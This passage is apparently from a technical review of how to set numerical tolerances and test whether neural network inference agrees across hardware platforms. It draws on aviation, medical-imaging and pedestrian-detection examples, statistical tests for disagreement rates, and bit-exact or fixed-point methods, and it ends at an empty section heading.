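Top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is correct, has no simple formula of this kind because the effect of a tolerance depends on how many images have small decision margins. Valot and colleagues try different values of the tolerance T, assume that every score moves by up to T in the most damaging direction, and count the answers that would remain correct. They then interpolate between the results to find the tolerance for the required accuracy.

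Suppose a classifier gets 940 of 1,000 test images right and needs 930, so it can lose ten. By the margin rule, T puts at risk every correct answer with a margin of 2T or less:

| Trial tolerance T | Correct answers at risk | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 93.9% |
| 0.010 | 6 | 93.4% |
| 0.020 | 14 | 92.6% |

Interpolation suggests a tolerance, T, of 0.015 for 93.0% accuracy. This may be unsafe, because accuracy falls in steps as T reaches half of each image's margin. Sorting the margins gives the exact limit for the test set. If the eleventh-smallest margin among the correct answers is 0.026, T must stay below 0.013.

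For object detectors, the paper uses intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It moves each edge of the predicted box by the tolerance, in whichever direction reduces the overlap most. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 by 100 pixels and the predicted box, entirely inside it, is 36 by 90, the IoU is 3,240 / 4,000 = 0.81. With a tolerance of one pixel, every edge moves inwards, so the predicted box shrinks to 34 by 88 and the IoU falls to 0.75.

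The same shift has a larger effect on the box around a distant pedestrian. If the true box is 8 by 20 pixels and the predicted box inside it is 7 by 18, the shift lowers the IoU from 0.79 to 0.50. A detection typically counts as correct only if its IoU is above 0.5, so this one would no longer count. The developer can repeat the calculation for several tolerances to find the largest one that keeps the detector's overall score above its limit.

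This calculation assumes that both versions report the box, so a detector also needs a tolerance for its scores and a comparison of the two versions' final lists of boxes. Each of the paper's experiments estimates a single number, so neither tests the paper's methods for classes or boxes.

### Objections to the tolerance method

With the safe bound for R², the argument is a proof for the 4,288 test samples, because the team checked the difference on each of them, but it is only an estimate for data from the next flight. Valot and colleagues used the test set for simplicity. They suggest that future work could prove a bound for T or limit the probability of exceeding it, perhaps with inputs chosen for that purpose.

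For some small networks, it is possible to calculate a guaranteed bound on how much the outputs of two versions differ. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) does this for a network and a compressed version of it. It applies the method to ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The bound overestimates the true difference, so it can confirm that the original network is safe but cannot show that it is unsafe. A bound for T would have to cover a change of platform rather than a change of network.

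Applying T to every sample prevents a dangerous change in an individual estimate from being hidden by an average. If the team had only remeasured the MAE on the target, about 70 of the 4,288 estimates could have been wrong by nearly the full range without exceeding the MAE limit. But the method treats all samples alike, while an underestimate matters more when a helicopter is close to its maximum weight. The paper leaves the choice of metrics to the applicant, who could set a stricter limit for heavily loaded helicopters and derive a separate tolerance from it.

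Numerical differences also leave less room for other errors, such as those caused by ageing sensors or by flight conditions that the test data did not cover. If the implementation uses the whole 0.017, any further error could break the limit. The 2025 paper does not address this. Its follow-up, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026), partly does, by treating numerical error as one part of the total and aiming to keep it negligible. It requires the output to change by less than 0.001 when every input changes by one unit in its last digit.

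A simple precaution would be to set the tolerance for implementation differences at only a tenth of the spare accuracy. The MAE tolerance would then be 0.0017, which is still more than 2,000 times the difference measured at FP32.

### A tumour outline and a pedestrian detector

The following two cases are invented illustrations of how the method could work outside aviation.

Suppose a network outlines tumours with an average volume error of 8.5%, and the limit is 10%. By the paper's formula for percentage errors, changing each volume by a fraction T can raise the average error by up to T × (1 + 0.085). The average error can rise by 1.5 percentage points before it reaches the limit, so T can be as large as 0.015 / 1.085, or about 1.4% per tumour.

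That tolerance would not protect a referral decision, since the drop from 503 to 497 mm³ was only 1.2% but crossed the hospital's 500 mm³ threshold. The developer could add a test that stored scans lead to the same referral decisions on every platform. The software could also mark every tumour within 1.4% of the threshold, roughly 493 to 507 mm³, as borderline for a doctor to check.

The developer can also convert a tolerance on voxel scores into a maximum change in tumour volume. If the software marks a voxel as tumour when its score is above 0.5, and four voxels in a scan score within 0.001 of that cut-off, then score differences of up to 0.001 can change the volume by at most four voxels. Repeating the count for each scan shows which patients are close to a different decision.

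The pedestrian detector found 9,900 of 10,000 people on the workstation and needed to find 9,850, so it could miss 50 more and still meet the requirement. Letting the change of platform account for all 50 would be hard to justify, because rain and dirty cameras will cause further misses. Suppose the team allows five misses from the change of platform. It then finds the sixth-lowest score among the pedestrians detected on the workstation. If that score is 0.504 and the cut-off is 0.50, a tolerance just below 0.004 limits the loss to at most five of those pedestrians.

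The drop in the pedestrian's score from 0.91 to 0.12 would exceed this tolerance. The team would also have to set a limit on how much box positions can differ.

### The dispute over bit-exact results

Aviation researchers have disagreed about whether to allow an implementation any numerical tolerance. In 2023, Gauffriau and colleagues interpreted the draft standard ED-324 as requiring the trained model's execution to be "exactly reproduced" on the target. In 2025, Valot, Pagetti and colleagues considered the draft's objectives open to interpretation and proposed the tolerance method to avoid requiring exact reproduction. In 2026, mostly the same team required bit-exact replication for a newer weight estimator.

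The team simplified the newer network by replacing functions that need exponentials with clamps, which cut values off at 0 and 1. This probably made exact agreement easier, because platforms often approximate exponentials differently. The team built nine versions for two avionics processors, five using 32-bit floating point and four using 16-bit integers. Eight matched the trained model on the test set of 2,110 samples. The integer versions presumably matched a 16-bit reference, since their outputs could not generally equal 32-bit ones. The ninth version failed because its compiler used fused multiply-add instructions. Switching these off with a strict compiler setting restored the match.

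Because the implemented model matched the trained model bit for bit, the team did not need to test its accuracy separately. They measured the trained model's average error at 1.9% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, against a limit of 3%, and applied that result to the implemented model. They did not have to derive a tolerance for differences between the two models or leave room for them within the error limit. This is good evidence that bit-exactness is practical for a small network on a simple processor, but little evidence that it is practical for a large imaging network on a GPU.

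An equality check can also find mistakes too small for a tolerance to catch, such as the one-step rounding mistakes in Chen's tests. A tolerance can catch larger mistakes, such as giving two kernels different inputs, which moved some results by tens of thousands of steps. An undetected one-step mistake matters for a safety decision only if its effects build up through the network, and a tolerance on the final output would limit that buildup.

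Equality is also easy to check. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* explains that a hash (a short code calculated from data) of one result deep in a network can serve as a fingerprint of the computation before it. An engineer could then compare two hashes instead of millions of numbers. The study obtained bit-exact results on NVIDIA hardware without slower settings, but only for programs that avoid floating-point atomic operations and with a record of details such as the GPU model and the exact weights. It is therefore evidence that a result can be repeated exactly on the same kind of GPU, but not that it can be reproduced on a different kind.

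Software written for the purpose can make results agree across different kinds of hardware. Donaghy and colleagues let outsiders check any step of a language model's initial training on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips, and x86 or ARM processors. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports bit-identical results on a CPU and a GPU. Its integer version of SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects in images, left all 65,536 pixels of the selected mask unchanged. The study compares its speed only with its own slower baseline, not with optimised floating-point software.

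The main argument against requiring bit-exactness is that it means giving up ordinary libraries. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* points out that NVIDIA's cuDNN does not guarantee bit-exactness across GPU architectures. Gauffriau and colleagues consider the optimisations in such libraries hard, if not impossible, for a programmer to reproduce without using the libraries. Even the 2026 helicopter paper, which adopts bit-exactness, warns that rigidly fixing the algorithm for every operation rules out hardware-specific optimisations and significantly reduces efficiency.

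Bit-exact agreement may also bring little benefit. The 2025 weight estimator's average error was about 75,000 times its largest FP32 difference on the embedded processor, so removing that difference would not have noticeably improved its estimates. A bit-exact copy also keeps any sensitivity the original model has to rounding in its inputs, so the 2026 team set a separate stability limit.

Requiring bit-exact results is therefore reasonable when the developer controls the code and the processor is simple, as in the helicopter, or when two identical computers check each other. For an imaging network on a hospital's GPU, a tolerance on the scores combined with a test that the decisions match will usually be more practical, because the developer can keep the vendor's fast libraries.

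## Testing whether two platforms agree

Once a developer has set a tolerance, they run the same images on both platforms and check whether the results agree within it. The setup needs care, because a mistake such as using the same processor twice can produce perfect agreement even if the platforms differ. The developer also needs enough images of the right kind to support the intended claim.

### Preparing the test

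The developer first records everything that could change the arithmetic. Li logs the processor, memory, GPU, driver, library versions, random seeds and determinism settings. A product team should also record the precision settings, the number of processor cores, the batch size and a hash of the model file or compiled engine. Batch size is easy to forget, but it can change decisions. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran altered images through two TensorRT classifiers in batches of 256 and then one at a time, and five of about 50,700 decisions changed.

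Next, the developer confirms which processor and kernels the run used, because software can fall back to the CPU without warning, as it did in Shin's tests. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* recommends reading this from the log of each run, not from the list of options that the software shows at startup. The developer can also check the timing. The study's fivefold speedup on one board suggested that the board was using a special multiplication instruction, because the smaller size of 8-bit weights could explain only a fourfold speedup. In an earlier trial, two boards had also given identical outputs, but this was no evidence that different kernels agree, because both boards had used the same generic kernels.

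The third step is to run the same input repeatedly on each platform to check for determinism. Ten identical results are weak evidence of determinism. If a different output appears in 1% of runs, ten repeats will miss it 90% of the time, while 300 repeats will miss it only 5% of the time. The developer should restart the program between some of the repeats, because automatic tuning may choose kernels only at startup.

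*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a decision-making network can be compressed, establishes a noise floor by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and input orders and counting how many decisions change. The same baseline is useful for comparing platforms. If 2 of 1,000 decisions change between runs on the reference platform and 3 of 1,000 change on the target, changing platforms may have had little effect.

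### Outputs, layers and decisions

The developer then gives both platforms identical tensors, the arrays of numbers that enter the network after decoding and resizing. The simplest way is to prepare the images once, save the arrays and check that their hashes match on both machines. Without identical inputs, a difference in image preparation could look like a fault in the network's arithmetic.

The developer first compares the two platforms' final scores, recording the largest difference for each image and whether it exceeds the tolerance. Invalid results need a separate check. In most programming languages, any "greater than" comparison with "not a number" is false, so a program that counts differences greater than 0.001 will overlook an output that is not a number.

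If the scores differ too much, the developer works through the network's layers to find the cause. *Mind the Gap* automates this search by calculating the average absolute difference after each operation and looking for the operation where it grows fastest. Suppose the averages after four operations are 0.0000002, 0.0000003, 0.004 and 0.005. The third operation is the likely cause, even though the difference is largest after the fourth.

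This search needs a tolerance too, because 32-bit results may already differ after the first convolution. In the ARM study, two sets of kernels agreed there on an average of only 2.6 of 23 stored binary digits, but on 15.3 at the output. An early difference can therefore shrink before it reaches the output. Requesting intermediate results may also stop a compiler from merging operations, so the developer should check that the request doesn't change the final scores.

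Next, the developer compares the decisions, even if every score is within the tolerance, because a small change can still move a score across a cut-off. For a detector, this means comparing the final lists of boxes after the software has removed duplicates.

Finally, the developer repeats the comparison starting from the stored image files. If no decisions changed with identical tensors but 12 change with the image files, the cause is probably in decoding, resizing or scaling.

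### Li's three-tier protocol

Li's 2025 protocol combines several of these steps. Its three tiers compare final outputs, results inside the network and task results such as classes or boxes. Two outputs, y and y′, pass the first tier if

max|y − y′| ≤ atol + rtol × max|y′|

Here, max means the largest value in the output, atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol is a relative one. Li set rtol to 0.00001. With an atol of 0.001 and a largest score of 20, the scores may differ by up to 0.0012. Because the limit depends on the largest score, a very small score in the same output could differ by a large fraction of its value.

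Li tested 19 models, comparing a CPU with a GPU and with compiled versions of the models:

| Absolute tolerance | Checks passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 120 of 168 | 71.4% |
| 0.00001 | 120 of 168 | 71.4% |
| 0.0001 | 120 of 168 | 71.4% |
| 0.001 | 124 of 168 | 73.8% |
| All four | 484 of 672 | 72.0% |

In the table, making the tolerance 1,000 times looser removed only 4 of the 48 failures. Most rounding differences would have passed well before then, which suggests that small numerical differences were not the main cause of failure, although Li concludes that they were. Li's own classification fits the results better, since it mainly attributes the failures to the ordering of results and to operations that a platform only partly supports.

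The code in Li's appendix also counts any crash as a failed check. As printed, it cannot compare a CPU with a GPU, because PyTorch moves a model instead of copying it. The model meant for the CPU ends up on the GPU, and the run stops with an error. Li presumably used different code for the reported tests, since most of them passed. A developer can avoid both problems by loading two separate copies of the model and reporting crashes separately from numerical failures. The 28% failure rate is a share of checks, not of images, so it does not estimate how often a user would see a different answer.

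### The detector that kept different boxes

Li's case, in which a CPU and a GPU kept different boxes, shows why the third tier is necessary. Object detectors remove duplicate boxes with a step called non-maximum suppression. It keeps the highest-scoring box, discards the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats with the rest.

Suppose box B overlaps both A and C, but A and C do not overlap each other. A and B have equal scores, and C has a lower one. If the software takes A first, it discards B and keeps C, so it reports two pedestrians. If it takes B first, it discards both A and C and reports one.

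Li fixed the disagreement by sorting the boxes by score and then by the coordinates of one corner. The final boxes then agreed at a tolerance of 0.00001, and the compiled model kept its speed advantage.

This repair works for exact ties, which Li identifies as the cause. It does not help if one platform scores A at 0.8000001 and B at 0.8000000 and the other reverses those scores, because the software still sorts by score first. Rounding scores to four decimal places before sorting would fix that example, but two scores on either side of a rounding boundary could still sort differently. So a developer who adopts a fixed sort order still needs to compare the final boxes.

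### How many images are enough

If two platforms disagree on a share p of all inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Li, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a true rate of 1%: a test of 100 inputs would find nothing 37% of the time. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

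*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when a side effect never appears in a trial. If two platforms agree on all 100 scans in a test, the developer can claim only that the disagreement rate is below 3%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 scans with no disagreements, or about 4,750 scans in total if one disagreement appears.

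For a camera that takes 30 frames a second, even a 0.1% disagreement rate means the platforms differ on almost two frames a minute. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million independent images, though they would not need labels.

When there are some disagreements, the developer should report a range as well as the observed rate. Shin's GPU and CPU disagreed on 39 of 1,000 images, or 3.9%. The simplest 95% interval is

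0.039 ± 1.96 × √(0.039 × 0.961 / 1,000) = 0.039 ± 0.012,

or 2.7% to 5.1%. This formula works badly for rare events. With no disagreements, for example, it gives a range of 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which *Sirius-Tiamat* uses, avoids this problem:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.039, n = 1,000 and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is 2.9% to 5.3%. Shin's other mismatched pairs that shared the same scales disagreed on 35 to 42 images (3.5% to 4.2%), all within this interval, so there is little reason to rank one pair above another.

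These calculations assume independent inputs, but a thousand consecutive video frames may contain only a few different scenes, and the slices of one patient's scan are closely related. Sampling one frame per scene, or counting patients instead of slices, is safer.

They also assume that the developer chose the sample size in advance. A team that keeps adding images until the result looks good will pass too often. Li and colleagues designed ProCerDCL to allow repeated checks without raising the risk of a false pass. One of its methods divides the permitted error among the planned checks. With five checks and a total error of 5%, each check must use a 99% confidence level, so finding no disagreements supports a limit of about 4.6/n instead of 3/n. ProCerDCL can also return "inconclusive" when there are too few data to justify a pass or fail.

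### Equal accuracy, different answers

Accuracy figures cannot replace this count of disagreements. Suppose two workstations each classify 950 of 1,000 scans correctly:

| | Target right | Target wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference right** | 930 | 20 |
| **Reference wrong** | 20 | 30 |

Accuracy is 95.0% on both platforms, but they give different answers for at least 40 patients. The number could be higher if there are more than two classes, because the platforms may give different wrong answers for some of the 30 scans that both got wrong.

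Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called such changes between right and wrong "flips" and found them in compressed language models whose accuracy had barely changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 they answered different questions correctly.

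McNemar's test is the usual way to compare two classifiers on the same images. It uses only the images that exactly one platform got right. If b is the number that only the reference got right and c is the number that only the target got right, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

In the table, b and c are both 20, so the statistic is 0 and the test finds no difference. If the split were 30 and 10, the statistic would be 10, which would be strong evidence that the target is less accurate. Both cases have 40 changed answers. McNemar's test can therefore detect that one platform is more accurate than the other but cannot show that they agree.

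Without the missing table, Shin's result could be either very strong or weak evidence that the GPU and CPU differ in accuracy. The GPU's accuracy was 1.2 percentage points higher, which means 12 more correct answers if both figures come from the same 1,000 images. If only the GPU was right on 12 of the 39 disagreements and only the CPU was right on none, the evidence would be very strong (p = 0.0005 in an exact test). If the counts were 25 for the GPU and 13 for the CPU, with one image that both got wrong in different ways, the evidence would be weak (p = 0.07). Publishing the four counts would show the actual split.

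A developer who wants to show that accuracy is equivalent needs a different test. Singh recommends declaring a margin in advance and using two one-sided tests to show that the difference is smaller than that margin in both directions. For a share d of images that exactly one platform gets right and a margin m, the number of images needed is about

n = 8.56 × d / m²

Using 8.56 in the formula gives an 80% chance of passing if the true accuracies are equal. Singh's formula uses 6.18, which gives only about a 60% chance because the result has to pass both tests. With d = 0.04 and a margin of one percentage point, the developer needs about 3,400 images. The result doesn't show whether the platforms agree on individual patients, so the developer should also report the disagreement rate.

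### Choosing the images

To estimate how often decisions change in use, the developer needs a random sample of the scans or road scenes that the product will encounter. Such a sample is inefficient for finding faults, because most of its images have large decision margins. Li and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately corrupting the weights in one layer of a compiled classifier. They then tested it on 1,000 ordinary images and on copies of 30 images with random noise added:

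| Size of the error in the weights | Changed labels, ordinary images | Changed labels, noisy images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 1,000 | 0.025% |
| 2% | 0 of 1,000 | 0.038% |
| 20% | 1 of 1,000 | 0.21% |
| 120% | 18 of 1,000 | 3.8% |

The noisy-image column counts only cases where the original model kept its label and the compiled model changed its label. The 2% error is visible there only because the team ran 4 million noisy images for each row.

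Real faults can be easier to find. One converter bug made the software use the nearest pixel instead of blending neighbouring pixels. This changed 52 of 10,000 predictions on ordinary images and 6.5% of those on noisy images. An ordinary test of 1,000 images would have had a 99% chance of catching at least one change. A second bug changed 1,942 of 10,000 predictions on ordinary images, but the noise tests on 30 images rejected the compiled model for only 21 and passed it for three. A small set of difficult images can therefore miss a fault that affects only some kinds of input.

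To build a fault-finding set, the developer can run a large collection of unlabelled images on the reference platform and keep those with the smallest margins. The ARM study supports this choice. Quantisation changed the labels of 27 of 1,000 images, and the original model's average confidence on those 27 was 0.42, compared with 0.83 overall. The set should also include rare but dangerous cases, such as a child partly hidden by a parked car or a tiny lesion, whatever their margins. It should include some images that the model classifies confidently too, because conversion faults can change those predictions.

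The developer must report results for the representative sample and the near-ties separately. Suppose two platforms disagree on 3 of 3,000 scans in the representative sample, or 0.1%, and on 200 of 1,000 near-ties, or 20%. The combined rate of 203 in 4,000, or 5.1%, describes neither ordinary use nor the difficult cases. The two separate rates can both be correct, because if near-ties make up 0.5% of ordinary scans and the platforms disagree on 20% of them, that alone produces disagreements on 0.1% of ordinary scans.

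Testers can use the random sample to estimate how often the two platforms disagree. They use the fault-finding set to find cases to investigate, so even one confident prediction that changes between platforms deserves an explanation.

### Tools that search for disagreements

Researchers have automated parts of this work to find bugs in deep learning software. They use differential testing, which gives the same input to two programs that should produce the same result. CRADLE, an early tool from 2019, ran existing models on different frameworks and compared their predictions. Its successor, Audee, automatically varied the models, weights and inputs, and found 26 previously unknown bugs. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that a person still has to decide whether a discrepancy comes from a fault in the software.

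CRADLE and a related tool, LEMON, needed existing models and tested only inference. *Muffin* (2022) generates new networks and tests training as well. Other tools test single operations, which makes a fault easier to locate but can miss problems that arise when a compiler combines operations.

Deciding what counts as a bug remains difficult. Centaur, the tool in *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026), looks for crashes and for differences between CPU and GPU outputs. It found 26 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, 18 of which the libraries' developers had confirmed by publication. The developers rejected one report because they considered the difference normal for floating-point arithmetic.

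Comparing a library's results on a CPU and a GPU also misses any mistake that the library makes on both. *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (Duan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares equivalent functions from seven libraries. It matches 2,563 functions in 676 groups and tests them with ordinary, extreme and invalid numbers.

A medical or vehicle developer could use these tools to screen a new accelerator or library version before running the product's own images.

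## Making platforms agree

When a comparison shows too much disagreement, the developer can change settings, replace the arithmetic or rewrite the network for the target processor. Changing settings takes the least effort, but it only makes each platform's own results repeatable. To get identical results from different processors, the developer has to fix the order and rounding of every operation, which slows most networks down and rules out some hardware.

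### Settings

The easiest remedy is to install the same versions of the framework, libraries and driver on both machines, turn on the framework's deterministic mode and turn off automatic tuning. In PyTorch, deterministic mode replaces operations that vary between runs with repeatable ones, and stops with an error if no repeatable version exists. With automatic tuning off, cuDNN picks its convolution algorithm by a fixed rule instead of by timing the candidates. TensorRT users can save the engine they tested and install that file on every machine with the same GPU model, instead of building a new engine on each.

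Almost any product benefits from these measures, but they slow the software somewhat because the repeatable kernel isn't always the fastest. A pinned library also stops receiving security fixes, so the team eventually has to update it and repeat the comparison.

Deterministic modes don't make two platforms agree, because the fixed rule can pick one kernel on the server's GPU and another on the hospital's. The documentation for Microsoft's *RepDL*, a library for reproducible deep learning, warns that even in PyTorch's deterministic mode, matrix multiplication, division by 10 and square roots can give different results on different devices. Division probably differs because some devices multiply by a stored reciprocal instead. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 8.00 / 3 gives 2.67, but 8.00 × 0.333 = 2.664, which rounds to 2.66.

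Batch size can still change the result. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a language model using them gave identical output in 1,000 runs, but with about 61.5% lower throughput, and that another team later reduced this loss to about 34%. A hospital can usually avoid the loss by processing one scan at a time.

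If a few layers cause most of the disagreement, higher precision in those layers alone may be enough, as it was for some of Wang and colleagues' models.

### Adding in a fixed order

Software can add a list of numbers one after another (sequential summation) or add neighbours first and then combine the results (pairwise summation). Kahan's method also adds them one after another, but it keeps track of what each rounding lost. On the three-digit machine, the sum 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes out as follows:

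- Sequential: 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and the same thing happens twice more. The answer is 1.00.
- Pairwise: 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.008. Then 1.008 rounds to 1.01.
- Kahan: the first addition gives 1.00 and loses 0.004, so the second adds 0.008 and gets 1.01, which is 0.002 too much. The third therefore adds only 0.002, and 1.012 rounds to 1.01.

The exact sum is 1.012, so sequential summation is the least accurate here. That doesn't affect agreement between platforms, because every platform that adds these numbers sequentially gets 1.00. Kahan's method is more accurate, but its result still depends on the order of the numbers, so two platforms that add them in different orders can still disagree, though less often.

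An exact accumulator makes a sum independent of the order of addition by keeping every digit of the running total in a very wide register and rounding once at the end. Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025) consider order-independent methods too inefficient for deep learning, so their library, RepDL, fixes the order instead, with sequential summation as the default.

A GPU can still compute many of a network's sums in parallel when the order of additions within each sum is fixed. Some ResNet-50 layers need 256 × 56 × 56 = 802,816 separate sums per image, while NVIDIA's A100 has 6,912 cores, so there is enough work for every core even if each sum runs on a single core. The last layer has only 1,000 sums per image, one for each class, so most cores would be idle there, but that layer is a small part of the work.

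Fixing the order of operations isn't enough for functions such as exponentials, which libraries approximate in different ways. RepDL rounds their results correctly, which means it returns the floating-point number closest to the exact value. Every platform therefore produces the same result.

Platforms also need a convention for fused multiply-add. RepDL lets the compiler fuse the two operations, while RepOps, the library that Donaghy and colleagues used to train their language model, forbids it. Either convention can work if every platform follows it, but a network that runs under RepDL on one machine and RepOps on another could give different scores. RepDL's choice looks riskier, because a compiler can fuse a sum of two products, ab + cd, in two ways that round differently.

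RepOps also handles subnormal numbers, the values closest to zero that a format can hold. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default. RepOps replaces them with zero on every platform to match the least capable device.

### What bit-exact libraries cost

Xie and colleagues expect RepDL to slow a network down "mildly" but publish no timings. The library supports only 32-bit numbers and part of PyTorch, and Microsoft describes it as an academic project, not for production use. A product team could use it as a reference in the laboratory, but would need much more evidence before installing it in a hospital.

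Measured slowdowns are available for an early version of RepOps, which takes the same approach. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, compared it with ordinary PyTorch on language models, using 32-bit numbers:

| Model | Extra inference time on a T4 | Extra inference time on an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | 74% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-1B | 218% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not reported | 98% |

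A 58% slowdown would hardly matter in a hospital if a scan took 0.16 seconds to process instead of 0.10. In a car whose camera takes 30 frames a second, a detector has 33 milliseconds per frame. With the same slowdown, a detector that normally needs 25 milliseconds would need almost 40 and would fall behind. These figures are only a rough guide for image networks, because the slowdown depends on the sizes of the matrices. It settled at about 35% on the T4 and 60–70% on another GPU for large matrices, but was around 200% for small ones.

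The table also leaves out 16-bit arithmetic, which modern GPUs run much faster than 32-bit. Donaghy and colleagues compared training speeds on a machine with eight GPUs and found that ordinary 16-bit PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast as 16-bit RepOps and 6.8 times as fast as the INT8 version. The INT8 version probably did better than 16-bit RepOps because integer sums are exact in any order, so it could make fuller use of the GPU's fast matrix units. Training includes work that inference does not, so neither ratio applies directly to a finished product.

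Platforms can also calculate in 64 bits and round the result to 32. Small differences then usually disappear, unless the result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. Arun and colleagues describe an earlier method in which the first machine records how it rounded such cases and the second copies it. This slowed the training of one language model by only 20–40%, but produced 18 megabytes of records per training step. The method suits an audit better than a hospital, where no other machine has already processed a new patient's scan.

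*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU, so the GPU can keep its fast kernels. An assessor could check a disputed result without owning that GPU. A CPU is probably too slow to run a large product this way, and the method covers only one vendor's matrix multiplications, not every operation in a network.

### Fixed-point numbers

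A fixed-point number is an integer with an agreed position for the binary point. With 13 binary digits after the point, 0.3 becomes 0.3 × 2¹³ = 2,457.6, which rounds to 2,458. Processors add these numbers as integers, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result unless a sum overflows. Multiplying two of them gives a product with 26 digits after the point, which the processor has to round back to 13.

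Geyer, Freitag and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference*, tested this at Airbus for aircraft hardware. They had in mind FPGAs, chips whose circuits the developer can configure. For the image classifier ResNet-18, they looked for the smallest number of digits at which the top class matched a 32-bit reference on every test image. For floating point, the count covers the significant digits, and for fixed point, those after the point:

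| Arithmetic | Binary digits needed | Estimated images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Floating point, simple sum | 13 | 243 |
| Floating point, exact accumulator | 11 | 144 |
| Fixed point, rounded to nearest | 13 | 1,106 |
| Fixed point, extra digits cut off once per sum | 18 | 553 |
| Fixed point, extra digits cut off after every product | 21 | 553 |

Fixed point with proper rounding was by far the fastest. A dot-product method that also tracks the rounding errors of the products raised agreement by a few percentage points at low precision but did not reduce the number of digits needed.

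Geyer and colleagues did not build a complete accelerator, so the speeds are calculated from how many arithmetic units would fit on one chip. The match with the reference was also tested only on a limited set of images. Two fixed-point implementations offer a stronger guarantee, because they must agree bit for bit on every input if they use the same widths, rounding and overflow handling.

Geyer and colleagues rejected INT8 because it matched the reference on only 85.80% of images for ResNet-18 and 54.69% for a classifier of handwritten digits. A faulty model file or mismatched input seems a more likely cause of the second figure than a limit of the format, because eight bits are normally enough to classify digits. Both results are weak evidence against INT8 in general, because at least 92% of the larger classifiers' labels stayed the same in the ARM study.

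*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, from November 2026, uses much wider integers: about 19 bits for weights and 64 bits for most sums. Lookup tables replace functions such as exponentials, and the conversion needs no calibration images. A small language model gave identical scores on an ARM and an x86 processor, and chose the same token as the floating-point version at 509 of 512 positions. The match between CPU and GPU covers only one matrix multiplication. Speed is the main obstacle, since the image-outlining model SAM 2.1 took 34 seconds even after a sevenfold speedup.

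According to the study, integers guarantee agreement only if the developer also fixes their widths, rounding and overflow behaviour. Power-of-two scales are a less demanding remedy for INT8, but they reduced agreement on Shin's processors.

### What ONNX leaves open

Even with exact arithmetic, two platforms can still disagree if they interpret the model file differently. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a standard for specifying the properties a network should have, notes that the ONNX model format has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematically precise definition of what a model does.

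Runtimes can disagree even on simple operations such as ONNX's Add. A signed 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so 127 + 1 doesn't fit. ONNX does not define the result, as Valot and colleagues noted, so one runtime may wrap round to −128 while another stays at 127. If the number is a class score, wrapping turns the highest possible score into the lowest. ONNX also does not specify the order of the additions in a convolution.

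### Generating plain C code

A code generator such as ACETONE or onnx2c reads an ONNX file and writes a C program with explicit loops for each layer. The loops fix the order of the additions, and the program doesn't call a library that could switch to another kernel. Gauffriau and colleagues add that such code suits aviation because engineers can trace each part back to the model and, since the memory and sequence of operations are fixed, can calculate the program's longest possible running time.

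Valot and colleagues used both generators for the network that estimates helicopter loads. On the NXP T1042 processor, the results from either one differed from the training framework's by at most 0.0000007, presumably because the framework adds numbers in a different order. A team that wants exact agreement could compile the same generated C code for its workstation and treat that version as the reference. It would still have to control the compiler, since fused instructions broke the match in one of Valot and colleagues' later builds.

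Missing operators are a practical problem. The team always had to adjust the exported ONNX file before the generators accepted it. Neither generator supported the recurrent layers in the weight estimator, so the engineers rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a modelling tool for safety-critical software. Vendors' own figures suggest that coverage is improving. emmtrix's *New Release* (2026) reports that a newer generator passes 1,416 of 1,802 official ONNX tests, or 79%.

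The C route had other benefits for the 2026 weight estimator. Because SCADE's code generator is qualified for aviation, Valot and colleagues did not have to test the generated code unit by unit. They stored the network's weights separately from the program, with a checksum that the computer verifies at power-on, so they can retrain the network without changing the code.

Plain C suits small networks. ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiplications per image. Even if it completed one multiplication and addition every clock cycle, a 900 MHz core like the T1042's would take more than four seconds per image, whereas the weight estimator had a limit of one millisecond.

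### Safety profiles: SONNX and NNEF

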